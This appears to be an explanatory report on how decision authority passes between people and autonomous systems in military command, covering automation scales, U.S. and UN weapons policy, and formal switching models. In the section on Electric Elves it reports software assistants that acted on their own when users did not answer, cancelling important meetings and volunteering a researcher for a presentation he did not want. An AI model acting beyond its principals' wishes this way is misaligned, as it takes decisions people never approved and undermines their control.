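# Transferring Decision Authority Between Humans and Autonomous Systems in Military Command: What Has Been Tested and What Has Not

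## What is a transfer of decision authority, and what would it mean to validate one?

Command and control (C2) is the exercise of authority by a designated commander over armed forces, through an arrangement of personnel, equipment, communications, facilities and procedures. This is the U.S. military definition, as given in *Command and Control*, a glossary entry from NIST, the U.S. standards agency. Machines have long done part of this work. They merge radar returns, rank threats and recommend targets, and some air-defence systems can fire without anyone pressing a button. The simplest way to divide decisions between people and machines is to assign them beforehand, but this fails when a radio link drops mid-mission or missiles arrive faster than a crew can look at them, because the person who should decide no longer can.

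A transfer of decision authority is a change during an operation in whether a person or a machine makes a given decision. Delegation moves the decision from a person to a machine, and takeover moves it back.

Authority here means the recognised right to make a decision. It differs from the ability to make the decision and from responsibility for the result, and a person or system can easily have one without another. A drone operator whose link has dropped still has the authority to call off an attack but can no longer do so. A missile battery with its launcher locked to manual is able to fire without having the authority to. Responsibility stays with the commander in both cases. The U.S. Army's doctrine manual on command and control, *ADP 6-0* (2019), states that commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. The same distinctions are central to the debate over meaningful human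 control, the standard that human control must be real and not merely formal. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, by Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, relates that standard to ability, authority and responsibility, among other concepts.

Under the Army's manual, commanders delegate according to their judgment of a subordinate's capabilities and experience, and reserve some decisions for themselves. This works fairly well between people, since a captain can watch a lieutenant for a year before trusting them with much. A commander cannot get to know a machine this way, so test results are the obvious substitute. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) considered whether a machine could meet each principle of mission command, the practice of giving subordinates an aim and letting them choose the method. For several principles,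 their answer was "Yes and No", depending on the machine's role and the people around it.

Some theorists would reject the idea that machines can hold authority. Pigeau and McCann (2002), in *Re-conceptualizing Command and Control*, assume that "only humans command". They define command as the creative expression of human will, and control as the structures and processes devised through command, including weapons and algorithms. Deciding when to pull a rifle's trigger is an act of command, while correcting the aim after each shot is control. On this view, a commander who lets a machine choose targets has not given away command, but has set up a process and must answer for it. That is a sensible way to talk about responsibility, and it fits the Army's rule. But it leaves open whether the process works, and someone still has to know when to let the machine choose.

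The right to change who decides is separate from the right to decide. The officer who may fire a missile is not necessarily the one who may switch the launcher to automatic. Sometimes an engineer has in effect made that choice years earlier. *Agility, Automation, and Autonomy* (Alberts, 2017) points out that designing and operating autonomous systems involves delegating decision rights, with poorly understood consequences.

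### How automation is graded

The best-known scale of automation has ten levels, from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything. It comes from a report on undersea robots, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). The table paraphrases the plainer version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

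| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
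| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

A human in the loop (level 5) must approve each action, while a human on the loop (level 6) can stop a machine that otherwise acts. From level 7 upward, the person finds out afterwards. Usage varies, though, and *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021) applies "on the loop" to a user who controls only the planning of the automation. Two studies of on-the-loop control may therefore have tested different things.

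A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore graded four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) gives the example of the U.S. Army's THAAD system, which intercepts ballistic missiles. It has fairly high automation of the first three functions and low automation of the last, so that a person controls the launch.

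How much harm a machine's mistakes do depends on the function it performs. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe an experiment by Ericka Rovira and colleagues in which participants had to find the most dangerous enemy unit on a simulated battlefield and pick a friendly unit to engage it. One version of the decision aid only listed possible pairings with facts such as distances. Three others made recommendations: a ranked list, a top three, or a single best choice. The aid was right either 80 or 60 percent of the time. Correct recommendations raised accuracy and saved time. Wrong recommendations lowered accuracy in all three versions that made them, especially when the aid was right 80 percent of the time. Wrong information did not do comparable harm. Evidence that people work well with a machine that sorts radar data is therefore a poor guide to how well they will work with one that picks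 targets.

All of this grades a system at one moment. Under a fixed allocation, the grade stays the same for the whole mission. With adaptable automation, the operator changes it. *What to Automate* (2013), a human-factors paper, gives the aircraft autopilot as an everyday example.

With adaptive automation, the system itself changes its share of the work. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo see a trade-off, because managing the automation gives the operator more work, but a system that changes its own share is harder to predict. In a middle course, a commander writes the conditions for a change before the mission and the machine only detects when they hold.

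### The steps of a transfer

A transfer starts with a trigger. Four are common: the link between person and machine drops, time runs short, the operator has too much to do, or the machine's estimate of its own accuracy falls below a set value. The first three shift decisions to the machine, and the last returns them to a person. If the link drops while the machine's estimated accuracy is low, neither can decide well, so the transfer rule has to include a default, such as holding fire or flying home.

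Lost links are fairly easy to detect, but operator overload is harder. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo list five ways to trigger a change: tactical events, the operator's performance, the operator's physiology, a model that predicts when operators will struggle, or a combination of these. In one of their experiments, the automation turned on if the operator noticed fewer than half of the changes on a map. They warn that such performance measures take tens of seconds to many minutes to detect a problem, which may be too slow for real missions. Event triggers work faster, but only for events that planners foresaw.

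Next, somebody has to learn that a change is coming. Cowen and Williams imagine an unmanned boat with seaweed round its propeller. The automation adds engine power to hold position, and a supervisor who watches only the position sees nothing wrong until the engine reaches full power. They want the display to show how fast conditions are changing, and in which direction, while the automation can still compensate.

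Designs differ in whether and how the operator must accept a transfer. The machine can request permission, announce that it will act unless the operator objects, or act at once, which Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo would allow for certain safety responses. Cowen and Williams prefer active consent because it keeps the operator engaged, except where there is almost no time. However, consenting adds to the operator's workload, and the thesis *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* counted this load separately when it compared a computer that suggests a reallocation with one that mandates it.

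The person and the machine also need to recognize the same change of authority. If the machine gives up control before the person has taken it, nobody is deciding. If both keep control, they may give conflicting commands. *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2008) gives the example of an autopilot and an operator steering one drone in different directions. The paper also criticizes most studies for having the machine accept the operator's inputs as they are, although operators make mistakes too. A machine that never refuses a takeover will allow some bad ones, but few commanders would welcome a machine that can refuse.

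After a takeover, the person has the authority to decide but is not yet able to, because they first have to rebuild their understanding of the situation, including what the machine has already done.

Returning authority to the operator then needs its own trigger. If overload caused the delegation, the overload ends once the machine takes over some of the work. A rule based only on workload will then promptly return that work to the operator, and authority could switch back and forth for as long as the attack lasts. Two possible remedies are to set the workload threshold for return well below the one for delegation, and to wait until the attack has eased.

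### Twelve tracks in ninety seconds

An invented case shows how these steps compete for time. A ship's air-defence team has 90 seconds to deal with 12 incoming tracks (objects the radar is following). Some may be missiles and others airliners. One officer checks them at 15 seconds each, so six go unchecked unless the officer delegates some to the machine. Leaving tracks unchecked is also a choice, since the ship then either holds fire on a possible missile or shoots at something nobody has identified.

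The machine could take the six tracks it classifies with most confidence, but a high-confidence classification can still be wrong. It could take the six that will arrive first, which leaves the officer the tracks with time to spare, but then the machine makes the most urgent and least reversible decisions. Or the officer could keep every track near a civil air route, where a mistake would do the most harm, but there may be eight of those, more than the officer can handle.

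Choosing also takes time. If the officer spends 10 seconds picking tracks, 80 seconds remain, enough for five full checks, and the machine gets seven tracks. Even a one-second delay leaves time for only five checks, because six take the full 90 seconds. An automatic rule avoids the delay, but the officer may not know which tracks the machine has. A rule the captain approved that morning also avoids the delay, but the captain approved it without having seen this attack.

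Giving the officer a veto over the machine's six tracks would put the officer on the loop. But an informed veto needs the same 15-second check, and the officer has no time left, so human control over these tracks would be only formal.

How much this matters depends on the machine's accuracy. If it classifies each track correctly 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 74 percent chance (0.95^6) of getting all six right. At 99 percent accuracy, the chance is about 94 percent. Real errors would probably cluster, since jamming or an unfamiliar type of drone could affect several tracks at once. The officer also makes errors, perhaps more of them at this pace, and the calculation should include those too.

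Suppose that after 45 seconds the officer has checked three tracks, and two of the three still waiting turn away. Only one check remains, so the officer has 30 seconds to spare, enough to take back two of the machine's tracks. Does the system offer them, or must the officer ask? The officer must also get the right two, and take over each one at least 15 seconds before the machine acts on it, to have time for a proper check.

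### What would count as validation

A framework for transferring authority has to settle such questions before the attack. It must state who makes each decision at the outset, what changes that, who may order or refuse the change, what happens if nobody responds, and when authority returns to its original holder. A rule that the operator can always intervene covers only one of these points, and in the example the operator has no time to intervene.

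Validating the rule empirically means gathering evidence from observation that it produces its intended results with the people and systems, and in the conditions, it was designed for. Writing the rule down and showing that the software follows it are not enough. A software check can confirm that a program hands over exactly six tracks every time without showing that handing over those six protected the ship. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo insist on such evidence for adaptive automation, writing that researchers must demonstrate its benefits and not assume them.

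Validating a transfer first requires measures that everyone has agreed on before the test. For the ship, these would include the number of missiles that got through, the number of airliners engaged by mistake, and the time each takeover took. Lower workload is welcome, but it doesn't make the transfer a success if the ship is lost. It would also help to record how often the officer was wrong about who held a given track, because the overall score can be good despite such errors.

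A switching rule's score means little on its own. The natural comparison is a fixed allocation facing the same attacks, such as a standing order that the machine always handles the six fastest tracks. If the standing order does equally well, the switching rule adds complexity without improving performance. Comparing the rule only with an unaided officer would make almost any automation look good.

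The operators and conditions also have to resemble the real ones, with trained crews, some of them tired, working with jammed radios against an opponent who adapts. In an exchange with David Kaber about levels-of-automation models, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that the field should move away from constrained artificial situations, and that such models may make predictions that don't match real-life observations. Realism is a matter of degree, and a simulator study with naval officers is still useful, but a result obtained with 12 tracks is weak evidence of what would happen with 40.

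Finally, the rule must be able to fail the test. The rule's designers should say in advance what result would make them drop it, and the trials should include attacks in which it ought to do badly, such as one where the machine reports high confidence in wrong assessments of several tracks at once. A demonstration that runs through a prepared scenario and ends with every missile shot down may show that the equipment works, but it gives no reason to prefer that switching rule to another.

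## What do the rules on autonomous weapons require when authority changes hands?

Most rules on autonomous weapons cover which weapons a state may build and how it must test them. They contain much less about the moment when a decision passes from a person to a machine, or back. The best known is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It replaced a 2012 version, which Human Rights Watch (2023) describes as the first policy of such detail that any country made public.

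The directive sorts weapons by what the operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone activates it. The directive calls an autonomous weapon "operator-supervised" if its design lets an operator step in and stop it.

These labels describe a weapon's design, but authority can change hands within seconds. Many weapons have several modes, and *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023) gives the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot as examples. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, reads the new version as making clear that a weapon with an autonomous mode needs a review. Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. They consider how the service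 plans to use the weapon, so a good switching rule could help it win approval, but the directive doesn't require one.

The weapons defending the ship with 12 incoming tracks would probably be exempt from this review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they target equipment and not people. The exemption is reasonable because crews can't keep up with such attacks, but it means that the weapons to which a crew is most likely to delegate go through ordinary acquisition channels instead. The phrase "time-critical or saturation" also describes only what the weapon is for, and doesn't specify the number of tracks or seconds at which the officer should switch.

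The directive doesn't cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that aren't weapons. It also excludes much of command and control, such as a program that drafts courses of action (candidate plans) for a headquarters. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating a kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system itself. That could bring some of this software under the directive.

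### Judgment and control

The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design leave the people who command and operate it "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. People who work with the policy disagree about what this means. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported a Defense Department official's assurance that the directive always keeps a human in the loop. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, calls a human-in-the-loop requirement a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). He is right about the text, which defines weapons that choose their own targets and sets out how to get them approved. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, reached the same conclusion in *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

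A person can exercise the required judgment well before the weapon fires. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), this judgment covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require manual control. A captain may therefore have met the standard before any missile appears, by approving a rule for when authority switches between human and system.

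Human Rights Watch objects that the 2023 revision deleted several references to "control", a word the U.S. had repeatedly opposed in international meetings. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. The difference affects what a test should measure. The ship's officer who holds a veto but has no time to check the tracks has a form of control without informed judgment. The captain who approved the rule that morning exercised judgment but may have no control once the attack starts. A test of control would measure whether a person can stop the machine in time, while a test of judgment would measure whether the person knew enough to decide well.

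Human Rights Watch also complains that neither version makes clear what an appropriate level is, or who determines it. For weapons that need senior review, the three officials determine it in practice, because they must verify before fielding that the interfaces, doctrine and training have been shown to allow appropriate judgment. However, the directive doesn't give them a measure to use. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The duties to test the machine and train its operators still apply under a waiver, but the officials no longer check that those operators can exercise judgment.

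### When the limits run out or the link drops

One clause of the directive comes close to a rule for authority transfer. A weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe, area and other limits consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or "obtain additional operator input" before continuing. The clause therefore specifies what triggers a transfer, that authority passes from machine to person, and what happens by default.

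Under the new version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a drone ordered to attack radars inside a ten-kilometre square for one hour must stop when the hour is up unless it obtains further input from a human operator. The 2012 version used the word "seek" instead of "obtain", so a drone that asked, got no reply and attacked anyway could arguably have complied. The 2012 clause also covered only time. The new version adds a limit on area, from which Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons unbounded in time and geography.

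The clause still doesn't specify how long the operator has to answer, which could be two seconds or two minutes, or what the operator is shown, which could be a full picture of the situation or just a flashing light. It also doesn't address problems inside the square, such as a bus parked next to a radar. It covers only the return of a decision to a person, and the directive has no matching clause on when an operator may or must delegate one.

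The older directive was clearer about lost links. It required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and engage targets that an authorized operator hadn't already chosen. The 2023 version has no such clause and mentions degraded communications only in a list of things that can cause a failure.

This deletion removed a plain instruction to designers, but it may matter less than it seems to. The 2012 clause was a condition for avoiding senior review, and reviewers could still approve a drone that didn't meet it. Under the 2023 version, a drone designed to start choosing its own targets when the link drops generally needs senior review too, because it has an autonomous mode.

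Weapons that defend uncrewed boats and vehicles are a harder case. The 2023 version of the directive exempts them from senior review if an operator supervises them, and Scharre points out that the operator no longer has to be on site and able to shut the weapon down by hand. Supervision from elsewhere depends on a communications link. By definition, a supervised weapon must let operators intervene even during a failure, and a lost link may count as one. If it does, the boat needs either a second link or a weapon that stops by itself when operators can't reach it, and the directive mentions neither.

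### What the Pentagon must test

The testing requirements also apply to exempt weapons. Tests must be realistic and include adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. After a weapon's initial operational testing, each new "operating state" needs further tests. Changes to the "state transition matrix", which shows how the system can move from one state to another, may require testing the whole system again. A launcher with manual, supervised and automatic states has six possible switches (3 × 2), and adding a hold-fire state makes twelve (4 × 3).

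The Department of Defense therefore treats switching as something to test, but the matrix describes the weapon and omits the crew. Testers could confirm that all twelve switches work without recording whether the officer noticed them.

The rules for interfaces partly address this. The 2012 version required interfaces to be understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The 2023 version adds that an interface should make clear which actions fall to the operator and which to the system. This requirement is appropriate if officers may lose track of who is responsible for what. Testing it would still require a measure, such as the share of tracks for which the officer is wrong about who is responsible, and the directive doesn't name one.

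DoD Directive 3000.09 doesn't set a pass mark for testing either. The 2012 version required tests and training to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, while the 2023 version requires them to provide "sufficient confidence" of this. Scharre and Human Rights Watch both regard the 2023 wording as weaker. It is also more realistic, because no finite number of tests can ensure that a weapon will always work as intended. But "sufficient" could mean almost any amount. If an automatic mode gets through 30 independent trials without a failure, that supports 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 9.5 percent. Bringing that bound under 1 percent takes 299 trials without a failure.

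The directive leaves it to the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on setting "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Scharre expects this work to help settle how safe an autonomous weapon must be to win approval. But the thresholds apply to how well the autonomy performs, so a launcher could meet one even if its crew struggles to take back control.

There is little public evidence of how the Pentagon applies these rules. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo the senior review. The Congressional Research Service says Congress has since required the Pentagon to report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and to notify Congress of waivers and of changes to the directive.

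### The 2026 revision

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), one aim is for autonomous weapons to respect the chain of command and operational authorities. That aim could become a rule on who may switch a weapon to automatic, or it could remain a general principle.

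A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether such a short deadline left enough time to analyze the risks to U.S. troops. He also worried that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to trigger incidents. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has issued the update since.

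A Senate committee has approved a draft 2027 defence bill that would make the central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", a legal requirement, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This would make the phrase harder for the Pentagon to drop, but it would not help testers measure it.

### Meaningful human control and allied policy

Much of the international debate has used a different standard, meaningful human control. In a 2016 briefing paper for UN delegates, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote that it requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; human judgment and action in time to matter; and accountability. The timing requirement bears most directly on takeover, but they didn't quantify it.

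*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 report by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), sorts practical controls into three types: those on the weapon, such as limits on its targets or running time; those on the environment, such as keeping civilians out of the area; and those on human-machine interaction, such as supervision and the ability to intervene. Commanders set limits on targets, time and area before the mission, and these limits still apply if the radio link fails. Supervision and intervention can transfer authority over a decision during the mission, but they need a working link and a person who is paying attention.

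Britain calls for "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean supervising a weapon live or only setting its limits in advance. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 policy on dependable AI, covers defence AI in general, including headquarters software that the U.S. directive leaves out. NATO's 2021 principles for responsible use of AI include the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour, and the U.S. directive contains nearly the same principle. Unintended behaviour is therefore, in a limited sense, a trigger for changing who has authority, but it wouldn't help an overloaded officer, because the machine may be working as intended.

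None of these rules sets out what a unit should do when authority changes hands. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, published a comparison of the allies' wording and attached five sets of draft unit procedures, because formal doctrine did not yet include any.

### The United Nations text

States negotiate on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. Their Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) has been drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), dated 18 December, records wording on which the group had provisionally reached consensus, though no part is final until the group agrees on the whole text.

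Its key phrase is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which the text treats as necessary for using such weapons lawfully. The phrase combines "judgement", the word the U.S. prefers, with "control", which it has resisted. Including both words may help diplomats agree, but it leaves open whether a weapon needs both judgment and control at the same moment. If judgment before launch and a way to switch the weapon off are sufficient, the captain's morning approval could again be enough.

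The group lists measures that states should take, and two of them bear on authority transfer. One is to ensure that the system cannot significantly change its mission parameters, for example through machine learning during the mission, without human intervention. This could restrict adaptive automation. If the ship's captain has approved a rule under which the machine takes six tracks, it changes no parameter by taking six, but it probably does if it learns during the attack to take eight. If the captain instead approved "as many as the officer can't handle", the machine might take eight, or all twelve, without changing any parameter.

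Under the other measure, people should be able to deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner", and/or the weapon should be able to destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that nobody can deactivate may still be acceptable if it eventually shuts itself down. Deactivating a weapon is also not the same as taking over its task. An officer who switches off the ship's defences in the middle of an attack still has to deal with 12 tracks, in less time.

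The testing clause recommends testing and evaluation, "including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments", so that people understand the weapons' capabilities, limits and likely effects. A generous reader could take "use" to include trained crews working under pressure, but a government that simulated only the sensors and the missile could also claim to have followed the clause. Elsewhere the GGE on LAWS recommends training, understandable interfaces and steps against automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It doesn't propose a way to measure whether any of these work.

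The treaty's members met in Geneva in November 2026 for their Seventh Review Conference. Jurist, a legal news service, reported that opposition from the U.S., Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The conference gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

The U.S. favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots criticized a delay in banning weapons that target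 people.

These positions mainly concern whether to have binding law and what to ban. A binding protocol that kept the December wording would require states to ensure human judgement and control, but it would still not specify when a person must be able to take over.

### Should the rules contain numbers?

The table shows how far each text goes towards a rule that someone could test.

| Text | Trigger for a transfer | Time limit | Measure of human performance | Pass mark |
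|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, 2012 | Engagement overruns its intended time; a lost link gives the machine no new targets | No figure; the commander's and operator's intentions | None | None |
| Department of Defense, 2023 | Engagement cannot stay within its intended time, area or other limits | No figure; supervised weapons must be stoppable before "unacceptable" damage | None, though reviewers must verify that operators can exercise judgment | None; thresholds left to later work |
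| GGE on LAWS, 2025 | None | "Timely" deactivation, and/or a weapon that stops itself | None | None |

The U.S. government has a serious argument for leaving time limits and triggers out of the rules. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it stated that the appropriate level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. A ship with 90 seconds to act and an underwater drone that is out of contact for a week can't sensibly share a time limit. Publishing a trigger would also help an enemy. If the enemy knows that every drone flies home when it loses its link, it can send them all home with a jammer.

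The argument against a phrase like "appropriate levels" is that nobody can check compliance with it. One navy could switch its launchers to automatic at 3 tracks and another at 30, and both could claim to have met the standard. After an accident, an investigator would find it hard to show that the level of human judgment had been wrong. Officials and former officials disagree about whether the directive requires a human in the loop, so a lieutenant on watch is unlikely to interpret it more reliably.

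Differences in context justify setting different values for different weapons, but not leaving any weapon without them. A general rule could leave the values open and still require each programme to write down its own trigger, time limit, measure of human performance and pass mark before testing begins. The Pentagon could include these in its existing reliability thresholds and pre-fielding review, but it has not done so in its test practice. Programmes would still need them if authority were fixed before the mission, because someone must decide what happens when the communications link drops.

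Keeping the numbers secret would deal with the jammer, and a country's own testers and legislators could still check them. Secrecy wouldn't work nearly as well for a treaty, because other governments would have to take the numbers on trust.

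## Which formal rules say when control should switch, and what were they tested on?

In research papers, engineers have written switching rules with explicit numbers for the triggers and time limits missing from the directives. These rules weigh the quality of a decision against delay and the effort of switching, since a person may make a better decision than a machine but take longer. Given numbers for all three, a computer can work out who should decide at each moment. One such rule ran for months among real users in an office. Two more recent rules, one of them for military planning, have run only in simulation.

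### Asking a person, but not forever

Under many early rules, the software chose once whether to decide by itself or to ask a person and wait. Because people don't always answer, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) proposed a transfer-of-control strategy in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, a planned sequence of who gets the decision and for how long. In their notation, H(5)A gives the human five minutes to decide before the decision passes to the software agent. A sequence can also include D, a step that changes the plan to allow more time, for example by postponing a meeting.

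A decision made at time t has the expected utility

EU(t) = EQ(t) − W(t)

where EQ is the expected quality of the decision, given who makes it, and W is the cost to the team of having waited that long. Quality covers both the chance of a right choice and the damage from a wrong one. To score a whole sequence, the agent weights each moment by P(t), the probability density of an answer arriving then. If the human has until time T and the agent decides after that, the score is

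EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) [EQ_H(t) − W(t)] dt + ∫_T^∞ P(t) dt × [EQ_A(T) − W(T)]

The first term covers answers that arrive in time. The second term is the probability that no answer arrives in time, multiplied by the value of the agent's own late decision.

Here is the ship's officer example again, with invented values. The officer's decision about a track is worth 10 and the machine's is worth 6. The officer has 20 seconds to answer. Waiting subtracts 1 on average when the officer answers in time, and 2 when the machine has to decide at the deadline. If the officer answers in time 70 percent of the time, asking the officer has an expected value of 0.7 × (10 − 1) + 0.3 × (6 − 2) = 7.5, which is better than the 6 from letting the machine decide at once. If the officer answers in time only 30 percent of the time, the expected value of asking falls to 5.5, and the machine should decide at once. The break-even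 point is 40 percent.

A deadline for taking a decision back from a person doesn't always help. If the cost of waiting rises steadily and the person is equally likely to answer in any given minute, waiting one more minute is as good a choice after an hour as it was at the start, so an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting. The agent should take the decision back when the cost of delay accelerates, as it does with an incoming missile. Scerri and colleagues also proved that no single sequence of transfers is best in every situation. In 70 percent of the problems they generated at random, the best strategy transferred control more than once.

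### Seven months in an office

The researchers tested their strategies on themselves with Electric Elves, a set of personal software assistants used at their institute at the University of Southern California. Each assistant, called Friday, could reschedule its user's meetings, volunteer the user for presentations and order lunch. Its hardest task was to decide whether the user would make it to a meeting on time.

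An early version learned each user's preferences from examples. If the user didn't answer a question within five minutes, it acted by itself, so it was in effect using H(5)A every time. One Friday agent cancelled a meeting with the division director. Another got no answer in time and cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, and a fourth volunteered Milind Tambe, one of the authors, for a presentation he didn't want to give. The fixed deadline gave the decision to the software whether or not the software was fit to make it. A launcher that switches to automatic after a fixed time without a reply would have the same weakness.

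The replacement chose a sequence to suit each situation. It used a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning under uncertainty that computes the best action in every state the system might reach (2,800 states for each meeting). Ten people used it heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and the Fridays usually made at least half of those changes on their own. The serious errors did not recur, and the remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early.

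This is real evidence, because people used the system for several months and the results can be compared with those of an earlier rule. But the designers ran this before-and-after comparison on their own research group. It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from the sequences, because the versions differed in more than timing. The new one weighed costs that the designers had set, while the old one had learned from examples. Scerri and colleagues concede that subjective user feedback makes it difficult to tell whether the decisions were optimal.

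The researchers estimated that users took five minutes on average to reply at their desks, an hour by handheld device, and two days when the question was whether to give a presentation. They also assumed that every reply was correct. That is reasonable when people report their own plans, but an officer identifying aircraft while under attack will sometimes be wrong. The model also treats each decision in isolation, although the researchers note that sending one person many decisions makes a prompt answer to any of them less likely. This effect is the main difficulty when one officer is responsible for 12 tracks.

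Users in the office could set limits, such as forbidding their Friday to act alone in the last five minutes before a meeting, and the planner then found the best sequence within those limits. A captain could similarly rule out automatic fire near a civil air route and leave the rest to the planner.

Where conditions are stable, a fixed strategy may work as well as an elaborate planner. The Fridays also ran auctions to choose presenters, and conditions varied so little between auctions that three lines of code, which always applied the same strategy, replaced the planner. On the logs of three past auctions, the two versions would have closed the bidding within hours of each other.

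Tambe's group later extended the strategies to whole teams of agents in DEFACTO, a tool for training incident commanders. Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, in *The DEFACTO System*, described their fire-fighting experiments as preliminary and reported very positive feedback from Los Angeles police and fire officials who saw demonstrations. In experiments with DEFACTO, human involvement didn't always help the agents, which is a problem for a model that assumes human answers are right. Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues (2008), in *Beyond the Elves*, wrote that "things did not go exactly as planned" when a sister system that monitored travel was deployed at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. That deployment didn't test the transfer rule.

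### Flip-Team: is it worth taking over?

Scerri and colleagues worried about people who don't answer. Flip-Team, a model from the University of Illinois, deals with a person whose attempt to take control may fail. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) treat the human and the machine as a team that tries to minimize a single shared objective function. At each step, either can stay idle or ask for a switch.

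Suppose the machine has control, and let P be the extra future loss from leaving it there instead of giving control to the human. Taking part in a switch adds a loss of H for the human, for instance in attention, and A for the machine. If the human tries to override without the machine's agreement, only the human bears this loss, and the attempt succeeds with probability p. If both agree to return control, the human is certain to get it, but both bear their losses. Compared with leaving the machine in control, an override changes the expected total loss by H − pP, and an agreed return changes it by H + A − P. The best choice is the one with the lowest expected total loss. The table uses H = 2 and A = 3.

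| P | p | Leave the machine in control | Override | Agreed return | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | Leave |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.5 | Override |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | Override |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −2 | Agreed return |
| 4.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.55 | 0.5 | Leave |

At p = 0.5, an override is worthwhile once P exceeds 4 (H/p), and an agreed return is better still once P exceeds 6 (A/(1 − p)). If p falls to 0.1, an override is no longer worthwhile at P = 4.5, because the human loses H = 2 whether or not the attempt works.

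The model also prevents the repeated back-and-forth switching that is the problem with rules based only on workload. If the human has control, the team gives it to the machine only when the machine's cost would be lower by at least H + A, or 5. At p = 0.5, authority therefore stays where it is when P is between −5 and 4.

However, the machine can't take control until the human requests that handover, no matter how harmful the delay is. This works poorly when a drone's radio link has just dropped or an officer has been knocked unconscious.

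### An error when overrides rarely work

As printed, Banik and Hovakimyan's theorem doesn't always give the option with the smallest loss. It leaves the machine in control if P is below H/p and no higher than A/(1 − p). It calls for an override if P lies between H/p and A/(1 − p), and an agreed return in all other cases. At p = 0.5, it gives the same answers as the table.

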